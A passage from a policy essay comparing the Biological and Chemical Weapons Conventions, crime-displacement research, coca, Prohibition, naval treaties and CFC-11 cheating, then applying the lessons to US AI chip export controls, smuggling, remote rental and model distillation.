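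Outsiders still disagree about how much the programme could have produced. Leitenberg says seven or eight reserve plants could have started making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* says Biopreparat could make 200 kg of dried anthrax or plague a week by 1987, which is about 10 tonnes a year. The first estimate is more than a hundred times the second, though they may count different plants, and dried powder weighs much less than wet agent.

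### Why Moscow cheated

The Soviet files on the decision remain secret. Zilinskas (2016) reconstructs the motives in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, largely from interviews he and Leitenberg conducted with former weapons scientists.

One motive was suspicion of the United States. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing germ weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that the US government was turning over to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet theory was that the work had moved to universities and companies, and a tour of empty army buildings could not disprove that.

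The Americans had also encouraged the suspicion. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued. The rest of the government found out in early 1971 and soon ended the deception. A Bangor Daily News (2012) article on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history reports that the Soviets appear to have made more anthrax because they falsely believed the Americans were doing so. But Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty, because none of the officials he interviewed suggested it had and the party documents he obtained never mention it. He may be right about the decision even if the false belief later increased anthrax production.

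Scientists wanted the programme because it would bring money to Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after Stalin and Khrushchev backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, reportedly said that the party would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but most of the scientists he interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential supporter. Ovchinnikov's main ally was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the old programme, whose colleagues had begun to doubt that it was worth keeping. Sagan described the same pattern in nuclear weapons laboratories.

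Zilinskas also lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret as a factor in the decision. This is the best evidence that inspectors might have made a difference, though he is inferring that secrecy mattered and has no record of the discussion. Inspections in both countries might also have calmed some of the suspicion, but they would have done nothing about Ovchinnikov's need for funding.

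### How the secret came out

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten infected meat. The United States suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the meat story plausible, and no outsider had a right to visit. A team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, could not start mapping where the victims had been on the day of the leak until 1992. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

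The wider programme came to light because Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. Over the next two years, British and American leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but repeatedly denied that it existed. In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites and left convinced that the work was offensive, although their hosts offered innocent explanations for the equipment.

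Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and promised to end it, but he left the same military officials in charge. In September that year Russia agreed to let the Americans and British into its military laboratories, then dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Money worked better than diplomacy at Biopreparat's plants, which opened to outsiders when the United States and Europe paid to convert them to civilian work. Leitenberg says that almost nothing leaked from the programme to other countries. When he wrote in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has gone back to saying that the programme was purely defensive.

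### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each government to declare any chemical weapons it has, the places where they were made or stored, and the factories that handle certain chemicals above set quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then checks the declarations.

The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War weapon that manufacturers now use in large quantities to make plastics. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors visited 200 industrial sites in 39 countries in 2025. Seventy of the sites handled scheduled chemicals, and the other 130 were chemical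 plants that could perhaps be converted to make weapons.

In these routine, cooperative visits, inspectors compare a site with its declaration rather than hunt for criminals. They also reach only some sites. The American Chemical Society counted more than 5,000 declared industrial sites by 2014, so visiting each one once would take more than 25 years at 200 visits a year. In practice, inspectors return often to the riskiest plants and may never visit others.

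The inspectors' greatest success was watching countries destroy their chemical weapons. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* lists India, Iraq, Libya and South Korea as the other countries that declared stockpiles when they joined. Albania declared one later. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in July 2023, as SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, confirms. Japan is still destroying weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War. By January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items it had declared.

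Any member of the convention that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site on that member's territory, declared or not. The accused government must allow the inspection, though it can cover equipment unrelated to the suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request by a three-quarters vote, according to NTI, an American security organisation.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. The U.S. State Department (2024) says it prefers to try diplomacy first. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines the case of Douma, a Syrian town where a gas attack killed about 43 people in April 2018. The United States, Britain and France responded with missiles a week later, without requesting an inspection. An accuser takes a big risk by requesting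 one, because it may have to reveal what its spies know, the accused can demand an inspection in return, and a cheat who cleans up in time can claim that inspectors have cleared it.

### Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed more than a thousand people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, then agreed to a deal with Russia under which President Bashar al-Assad joined the convention and gave up his chemical weapons. He declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out of the country in 2014, and other governments destroyed them.

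Assad then continued to gas his opponents. His forces dropped cylinders of chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that no country could give up because people need it to purify water. They also used sarin again, so Assad must have hidden some or made more. OPCW investigators have identified the attackers in seven cases: Assad's forces in most of them and Islamic State in the rest.

Inspectors noticed early that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Since 2014 they have reported 26 problems with it, but they could not make Assad resolve them. His government refused a visa to one inspector, according to the Daily Times, a Pakistani newspaper. In 2021 the other members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, but Russia shielded it from stronger action in the Security Council.

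The inspectors learned much more only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions, and in June the new government added a production plant and two storage sites to Syria's declaration. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* says that Syria reported finding more than 70 rockets and bombs, and ingredients for sarin. In August inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 empty bombs. In early November they also found equipment that Assad's forces had probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

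Even a cooperative government can lose track of evidence. The OPCW had asked Syria to leave 75 suspicious gas cylinders on a military base near Aleppo. When its inspectors arrived in January 2026, officials said the cylinders were missing, and the next day said they had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier. At the scrapyard, the inspectors found parts that may have come from the cylinders. By March, Syria and the inspectors had resolved only seven of the 26 problems.

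An Arms Control Association article argues that Syria may be the best evidence of the convention's success. This seems partly right, because Assad would have had far more sarin for the rest of the war if he had kept his declared stockpile. But he gave it up because he feared American bombs, and that fear faded once the chemicals had left the country.

### Novichok and tear gas

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Six months later, someone in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that summer after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained it. Britain blamed Russian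 military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. The treaty's members added Novichoks to its lists only after the attack.

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020. Russia invited OPCW inspectors, then set conditions that kept them from coming, the Daily Times reported. Navalny died in an Arctic prison in 2024. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's head at the time, replied that using any toxic chemical to kill someone makes it a chemical weapon, whatever its origin.

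The most frequent violations now involve tear gas, which the convention allows police to use but forbids as a method of warfare. Ukraine says that Russian forces have used tear gas and other toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022, often to drive soldiers out of trenches. The OPCW had confirmed tear gas in several battlefield samples but had never linked it to either army. In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, with the OPCW's help, concluded that a Russian drone had dropped a tear gas grenade on a Ukrainian position in September 2024 (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Russia has denied using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

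The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia* reports that 34 countries and the European Union want the OPCW itself to identify those responsible. The agency has a standing mandate to do this only in Syria, and members decide on other countries case by case. Arias told members in March that his staff could not investigate alleged gas attacks in Sudan on their own initiative either. The agency is also short of money. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

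### What can two treaties show?

Inspectors may not explain all of the difference between the two bans, because chemical weapons were easier to give up by the 1990s. The Soviet Union built the world's largest germ weapons programme under a ban that had no inspectors, while Russia and the United States destroyed nearly 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents under one that did. But Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet planner whom Zilinskas quotes, said that chemical weapons had "lost their significance" once armies had nuclear weapons, though the Soviet Union still could not let the Americans have more of them. When two rivals each keep a weapon mainly because the other does, as in the assurance game, inspectors are clearly useful because they can show each side that the other is disarming.

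The end of the Cold War also mattered. In 1990, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Better relations also made intrusive inspections acceptable, so the inspections were partly a result of the trust that people credit them with creating. That trust didn't exist in 1972, and the Soviet Union might not have joined a biological weapons treaty that required inspections.

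Stigma restrained countries under both treaties. Under the Geneva Protocol of 1925, many governments had promised not to use germs or gas in war, and most members of the Biological Weapons Convention seem never to have built germ weapons, even though nobody inspected them. Stigma also helps explain why the Soviet Union hid its programme, but it did not stop Soviet leaders from having one.

Inspectors made the clearest difference to what outsiders knew. The chemical inspectors began listing gaps in Syria's declaration within about a year. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet germ programme grew for 17 years after it was signed. Even a leak that killed dozens of people did not settle whether the programme existed. Knowing about the cheating did not stop it in either case. Gorbachev kept denying the programme after Pasechnik exposed it, and Assad kept dropping chlorine.

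### When the same laboratory can do both

Both treaties define a weapon largely by its purpose, so a new poison or germ falls under the ban as soon as someone means to kill with it. This is an advantage with a substance like epibatidine, but inspectors can measure what is in a tank and have to infer why it is there. Lists such as the chemical schedules are much easier to check, though Novichok stayed off them for more than twenty years.

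Stock lists are even less useful for biological weapons, because a laboratory can grow a large batch of anthrax from a single vial within days or weeks, whereas a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention still negotiated an inspection system from 1995 to 2001. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

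The UN inspections of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War tested how well inspectors could do with almost unlimited access and far greater powers than any treaty provides. Iraq told the inspectors that its plant at al-Hakam made animal feed. But they learned from foreign suppliers that in a single year Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria. That was far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq did not admit until 1995, after this discovery, that the plant had made anthrax and botulinum toxin.

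An AI regulator would probably need both kinds of rule. A compute threshold resembles the chemical schedules, because inspectors can check it but developers may find a dangerous method that it doesn't cover. A ban on building AI for mass harm would cover new methods, but testing whether a model can design a pathogen may involve much the same work whether researchers want to make the model safer or more dangerous. The growth medium in Iraq suggests that inspectors should compare the scale of supplies with their declared purpose. For example, they would have reason to visit a data centre that claims to serve customers but has hardly any.

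## When a ban blocks an activity, how much of it moves elsewhere?

Inspectors who shut down a biological weapons plant or a data centre still don't know whether the same work has restarted elsewhere. People who think bans are useless tend to assume that all of it has. Criminologists have studied the same assumption about burglars and drug dealers since the 1970s, because police forces kept hearing that crime would move around the corner. They measure displacement as a share of the crime that police prevented in the targeted area. It can be zero, a third, or more than 100%, in which case the policing increased crime overall.

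### How criminologists measure it

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for police, lists five things an offender can change when police intervene: the place, time, target, method or type of crime. It doesn't count a new dealer taking over from an arrested one as displacement, and calls that replacement. An AI regulator would have to count replacement too, since a dangerous model is no safer if a different company builds it.

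To measure how much crime moves from place to place, researchers compare three areas. The target area is where the police act. The buffer area surrounds it, and researchers look for displaced crime there because offenders mostly go to places they already know. The control area is similar to the target area but too far away for the policing to affect it, so it shows what would have happened anyway.

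Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 100 in the target area, rise from 100 to 120 in the buffer, and fall from 1,000 to 900 in the control area. Burglary was dropping by 10% anyway, so without the project we would expect 180 in the target area and 90 in the buffer. The project therefore prevented 80 burglaries in the target area and pushed 30 into the buffer. About 38% moved, for a net reduction of 50 burglaries. Without the control area, it would look as if only 20 of 100 had moved.

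Criminologists call this ratio the weighted displacement quotient and write it as a negative number when crime moves, here −0.375. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C*, a value below −1 means displacement wiped out the whole gain. A value above zero means crime fell in the buffer as well, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders often don't know where the extra patrols stop, so some also avoid nearby streets.

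Studies that look for displaced crime in a buffer, the area surrounding the targeted place, can miss some of it. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement*, a few displaced crimes are hard to detect among the many ordinary ones in a large buffer, while a small buffer misses those that moved further away. Most evaluators also stop counting within two years, so they miss any later displacement.

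### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier, for example with better locks or lighting. The evaluations included more than 570 checks for whether crime had moved or the benefits had spread, meaning that crime also fell beyond the measure's target. Crime moved in 26% of the checks, and benefits spread in 27%. In checks of nearby places, benefits spread more often (37%) than crime moved (23%). Only 13 evaluations had enough data to calculate a net effect, and in those the displaced crime was on average smaller than the gain.

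These percentages show how often crime moved, but give much less information about how much of it moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* notes that the reviewers recorded any result "consistent with" displacement, and recommends using the figures only as a general guide.

Newer reviews mostly agree. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covered 65 studies of policing concentrated on small, high-crime areas and found that benefits were more likely than crime to spread to the surrounding area. *Crime, place, policy, and politics* (Abt, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) looked at 17 systematic reviews and found no substantial displacement of crime to nearby areas.

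The largest experiment had a different result. In 2016 the city of Bogotá randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better city services such as cleaning and lighting, both, or neither. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, found modest improvements on the treated streets, but crime, especially property crime, moved to nearby streets. They could rule out a fall of more than 2% in total crime. In an earlier draft, they suggested that crimes with "a more sustained motive" move, whereas extra police can stop a crime of passion for good.

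According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, career criminals, addicts and people who offend for money are the most likely to find another opportunity when one is blocked, while a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket. When police closed down a street prostitution market in London, many of the women gave up prostitution because they had been in it only for easy money. AI companies have money, skill and a lasting reason to continue, so in this one respect they are more like career criminals than casual shoplifters. They can also move to another continent, far outside the buffer zone that an evaluator would check for displaced activity.

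### Coca: to another country

In the 1980s most of the world's coca grew in Peru and Bolivia. Colombian traffickers flew small planes south, bought coca paste and turned it into cocaine in Colombia. American radar and surveillance aircraft helped Andean air forces intercept the flights, most intensively from 1995, when Peru's air force began regularly shooting down planes that refused to land.

*Squeezing the balloon* (Friesendorf, 2005) traces what followed. Pilots who had charged about $30,000 a load in 1994 wanted about $180,000 by 1997. Peruvian farmers lost their buyers, and in nine months of 1995 the price of coca leaf in their main valley fell from $3 a kilo to 40 cents. Between 1995 and 2000, Peru's coca fields shrank by 81,200 hectares, from 115,300 to 34,100, while Colombia's grew by 85,300, from 50,900 to 136,200. The total for the Andes stayed near 200,000 hectares throughout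 the decade.

On these figures, displacement was about 100%, but there was no control area, and several other things changed at the same time. A fungus attacked Peru's coca. Colombia's big trafficking groups broke up, and their smaller successors couldn't afford to fly to Peru. Rebels protected new coca fields in parts of Colombia that the government didn't control. Friesendorf concludes that the air campaign was one important cause among several, and dislikes the popular comparison with a balloon that bulges in one place when squeezed in another.

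Cocaine production moves so easily because growing coca accounts for a tiny part of the drug's retail price. Most of that price is added in the countries where people use it, so a trafficker can pay farmers far more, or finance new fields, with little effect on what customers pay. High prices also draw in farmers whom the police have never targeted, and a study of the original offenders would not count them.

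Windle and Farrell (2012), in *Popping the Balloon Effect*, defend drug enforcement against this sort of evidence. They say traffickers who have to move lose time, money and contacts, and some give up. They also think the drug trade would have grown much larger without the police, because world trade and farming methods were improving fast. This is plausible, but they admit that nobody can know how large the drug trade would have been, so one could use the argument to defend almost any result.

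The later record gives their case little support. Andean coca cultivation fell from 221,300 hectares in 2000 to 149,100 in 2010, according to Colombia Reports. But UNODC's *Divergent coca crop cultivation trends in the Andean countries* reported that Peru was growing 55% more coca in 2009 than a decade earlier, and the UN estimated that Colombia alone had about 253,000 hectares in 2023. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes drug prohibition, quotes figures from the EU's drugs agency showing that street cocaine in Europe became 18% cheaper and 44% purer between 2014 and 2024.

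### Alcohol: to other suppliers

From January 1920 to December 1933 the US constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Breweries and distilleries closed or switched to other products, and other people supplied their customers. Smugglers brought whisky from Canada, families fermented grape juice at home, and bootleggers stole industrial alcohol. The government had ordered manufacturers to poison this alcohol. Bootleggers tried to remove the poison, but some drinkers died because they had failed.

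Nobody recorded illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated drinking from its effects, such as deaths from cirrhosis, arrests for drunkenness and admissions to mental hospitals. They found that drinking first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. Illegal suppliers thus replaced roughly half of the drinking that the ban had first removed, and the rest did not return while the ban lasted.

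Prohibition may not have caused all of the drop in drinking. Cirrhosis deaths were falling before 1920, and many states had already gone dry. After repeal, drinking took about a decade to return to its old level. By 1933, poverty and changed habits may have been holding it down as much as the law was.

Prohibition also changed what people drank. The economist Clark Warburton estimated in 1932 that Americans were drinking about 70% less beer than before the war but about 10% more spirits. A smuggler earns more from a lorryload of gin than from a lorryload of beer, for a similar risk of arrest. The same could happen with AI, since a company that accepts the risk of building a banned model has little reason to build one only slightly over the limit.

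### Warships: to another weapon

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning enormous new battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap many they already had. The treaty also fixed the ratio of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at 5:5:3. It limited cruisers, the smaller, faster ships that protect or attack trade, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a navy could have.

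Navies soon built cruisers right up to the limit. By the end of 1928 Britain (with Australia) and Japan had laid down 27 cruisers with eight-inch guns, and the United States was building its own. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on how many each navy could have, and a second treaty capped the numbers in 1930. Japan then built cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, which the new treaty counted separately, and later gave them eight-inch guns.

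Even so, far more shipbuilding stopped than moved to cruisers. The United States alone abandoned unfinished battleships and battlecruisers that would have weighed about 460,000 tons. All 45 eight-inch cruisers that the three navies built between the wars weighed slightly less than that combined. Congress might have refused to pay for some of the big ships anyway, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the treaty.

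The treaty also let navies turn some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan converted two, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Tonnage fell, but some of what remained went into carriers, which would make battleships obsolete. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### CFC-11: into secrecy

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out its production, with developing countries stopping by 2010. After that, the amount in the air should have fallen steadily as old foam leaked its remaining gas.

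Stephen Montzka of the US atmospheric agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the decline of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had slowed by about half since 2012, and that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Old foam couldn't explain the rise, so somebody was probably making the gas again, and the pattern of readings pointed to eastern Asia. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitors on islands in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of new emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found 18 Chinese factories that said they were using the gas, largely because it was cheap.

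China stepped up inspections, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. Global emissions fell by about a quarter in one year. The cheating had gone on for roughly six years when scientists published evidence of it, and it ended within about a year after that.

An expert panel that advises the treaty's members estimated that the secret factories had made 40,000–70,000 tonnes a year. By that estimate, illegal production at its peak was between a tenth and a fifth of legal production in the late 1980s, which was more than 350,000 tonnes a year. Most foam makers had switched to legal gases and had no reason to go back.

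The cheating was relatively easy to detect because CFC-11 leaks out of the foam, stays in the air for about fifty years and spreads around the world, and scientists were already measuring it. Even so, they could account for only about half of the global rise, because large parts of the world have no monitors nearby.

### What makes displacement large

The four bans differ most in whether people wanted the banned thing itself or only what it did for them.

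| | Coca, 1995–2000 | Alcohol, 1920–33 | Warships, 1922–36 | CFC-11, 2012–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Steady | Partly fell away | Weaker while relations were good | Strong for foam, weak for this gas |
| Gain from carrying on | Very high profit | High profit | An edge over rivals | A small saving |
| Substitutes | New land, same drug | Home brewing, spirits for beer | Cruisers and carriers | Legal gases |
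| Cost of moving | Low | Low | Low, in the same shipyards | Low |
| Detection | Easy to see, hard to reach | Weak | Strong | Weak, then strong |
| Total activity | About the same | Down by roughly a third | Down | Down by at least 80% |

Coca growing had nearly every feature that helps a banned activity move elsewhere. Drug users wanted cocaine and wouldn't accept a substitute, the profits were huge, farmers could replant on the next hillside, and governments could see the fields from the air but couldn't send police to them. CFC-11 was also cheap to make in secret, and nobody noticed for years, yet little of the trade came back because its customers wanted foam, which they could get legally.

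Substitutes can help a ban or undermine it. A legal gas that does the same job as a banned one takes away the reason to cheat, whereas a legal cruiser gives a navy another way to threaten the same rival. A regulator choosing what to restrict would need to ask what AI builders would do instead, and whether that would be any safer.

A ban can reduce the total amount of an activity and still increase the harm, if the part that moves becomes more dangerous. Criminologists call this malign displacement, and poisoned bootleg alcohol is an example. If a ban stops an activity but a fraction *m* of it restarts elsewhere, where each unit does *h* times as much harm, the total harm becomes *m* × *h* times what it was. The ban reduces harm only if *m* × *h* is less than one. If 40% of the activity moves, for example, the ban reduces harm as long as the displaced activity is less than 2.5 times as harmful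 per unit.

### How frontier AI compares

Most people who pay for AI want help with their work and wouldn't care how much compute was used to train a model, just as foam buyers don't care about the gas. If models below the compute limit were good enough, legal products could satisfy much of the demand. That becomes harder if the abilities customers want most are also the dangerous ones, as with a system that can do a scientist's whole job. Like the admirals, a government that wants AI to get ahead of a rival would look for whatever the rules had left out.

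Profits from AI are large, but they depend on selling openly. A bootlegger could supply a whole neighbourhood by word of mouth, whereas a company with an illegal model would struggle to serve millions of customers without a regulator noticing. The company could still use the model privately, for trading, hacking or designing its next model.

A compute threshold would probably have the same effect as the 1922 naval treaty's 10,000-ton rule. Developers would train models right up to the threshold, then put their effort into something it didn't count, such as using more compute each time a model answers a question. A regulator could count that too, as the naval powers did with cruisers in 1930, but that took them eight years, and AI developers change their methods much faster than navies build ships.

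Some parts of an AI project are easier to move than others. Researchers can fly to a more permissive country, as companies that want to edit embryos have considered doing, and a model's weights can cross a border in minutes. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is harder to relocate because it costs billions of dollars. Smugglers do carry AI chips across borders, but it matters more whether they could move enough to train a frontier model.

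Training a model also releases no gas like CFC-11 that a distant monitor could detect. A very large data centre needs power lines, cooling and many deliveries, which could reveal it, but a developer that needed far fewer chips would be much harder to spot.

Secrecy would probably make each project riskier, because a hidden developer would have no outside testers and fewer people who could object. If it made each project five times as dangerous, a ban would halve the total risk if a tenth of the work continued in secret and the rest stopped, but would raise it by two-thirds if a third continued. However, hidden developers would also have fewer chips and so would probably build weaker models, which could make the danger per project much less than five times as high.

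## What have existing limits on AI chips and models done?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. Chinese developers have responded by smuggling chips, renting them abroad, buying weaker Chinese ones, learning to train with less compute and copying stronger American models, but they are still several months behind American developers. In June 2026 the US government also barred foreigners from using two new American models, and within hours every customer had lost access to them.

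### What the chip controls ban

The controls require a licence from the US Commerce Department to export chips above a certain performance, but they don't forbid anyone in China to build a particular kind of model. For most of the period, the department's default was to refuse a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that until November 2026 sellers needed a licence to ship these chips to about 40 countries, or to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. Other controls keep China from buying the machines that print the most advanced chips.

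The first version of the US export controls covered only chips that were both very fast and quick at exchanging data with one another. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had slower connections, and sold it to China legally. The United States closed this gap a year later.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its limits on chip exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began judging applications case by case, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American buyers short of chips, and a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations warned that three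 million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. According to Graylin, China turned the chips down.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Its middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000. That would be enough for three training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting a month, if the buyers could gather the chips together.

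Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the culprit was somewhere among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese firms. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of its shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

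The Commerce Department opened its own investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the government delayed restrictions on a company it was already investigating for the sake of diplomacy. An international body would face similar pressure from every powerful member.

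Renting chips was easier than smuggling them because it was mostly legal. The controls applied to shipments, so a Chinese company could train a model on American chips in Malaysia without any chip entering China. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China had remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100 chips in 2026 and will have access to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The senators had also heard reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

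The Commerce Department tried to close this route on 16 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. A company that rented that many would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the limit itself is strict. The department counts the capacity of linked data centres together, so that customers can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between sites. Chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if the data centre starts serving Chinese customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

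The department also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, because it thinks chips are especially likely to leak from them. It is too early to know whether the trade will move to a sixth country. But developers had four years to build a rental business before the rule.

### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as last year. But its best chip does about half as many calculations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output is therefore equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of about 23 million.

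Even this small share depends partly on foreign parts. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips will use the Chinese kind. Another 510,000 will use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and half of all this year's chips will use a slower type that suits running models better than training them. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China will make in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%.

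Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, thinks the controls have failed. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he writes that "capability migrated rather than disappeared", and notes that Huawei put an advanced Chinese-made chip in a phone within a year of tighter controls. But a phone chip is a modest substitute for AI chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei has replaced less than half of the AI computing power that the controls kept out of China. Smuggled chips and computing power rented from foreign companies have replaced more of it than Huawei has, and the Institute for Progress expects about 65% of the computing power available to China in 2027 to come from American-designed chips.

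### Training with less, and copying

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with the chips they have. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Meta had used about 16,000 H100s that year for a model of similar ability.

This kind of progress is fast everywhere. Once somebody has built a model with a given ability, the compute that others need to match it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Some of the savings come from new methods, and some from learning what the leader did. Epoch AI notes that researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct a rival's work from public hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Knowing that an approach works also helps, because a laboratory will spend more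 on it once a rival has succeeded.

Distillation, the most direct form of copying, involves asking a stronger model many questions and training another model on the answers. The new model can gain much of the stronger model's ability with far less compute. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Beijing rejects the accusation.

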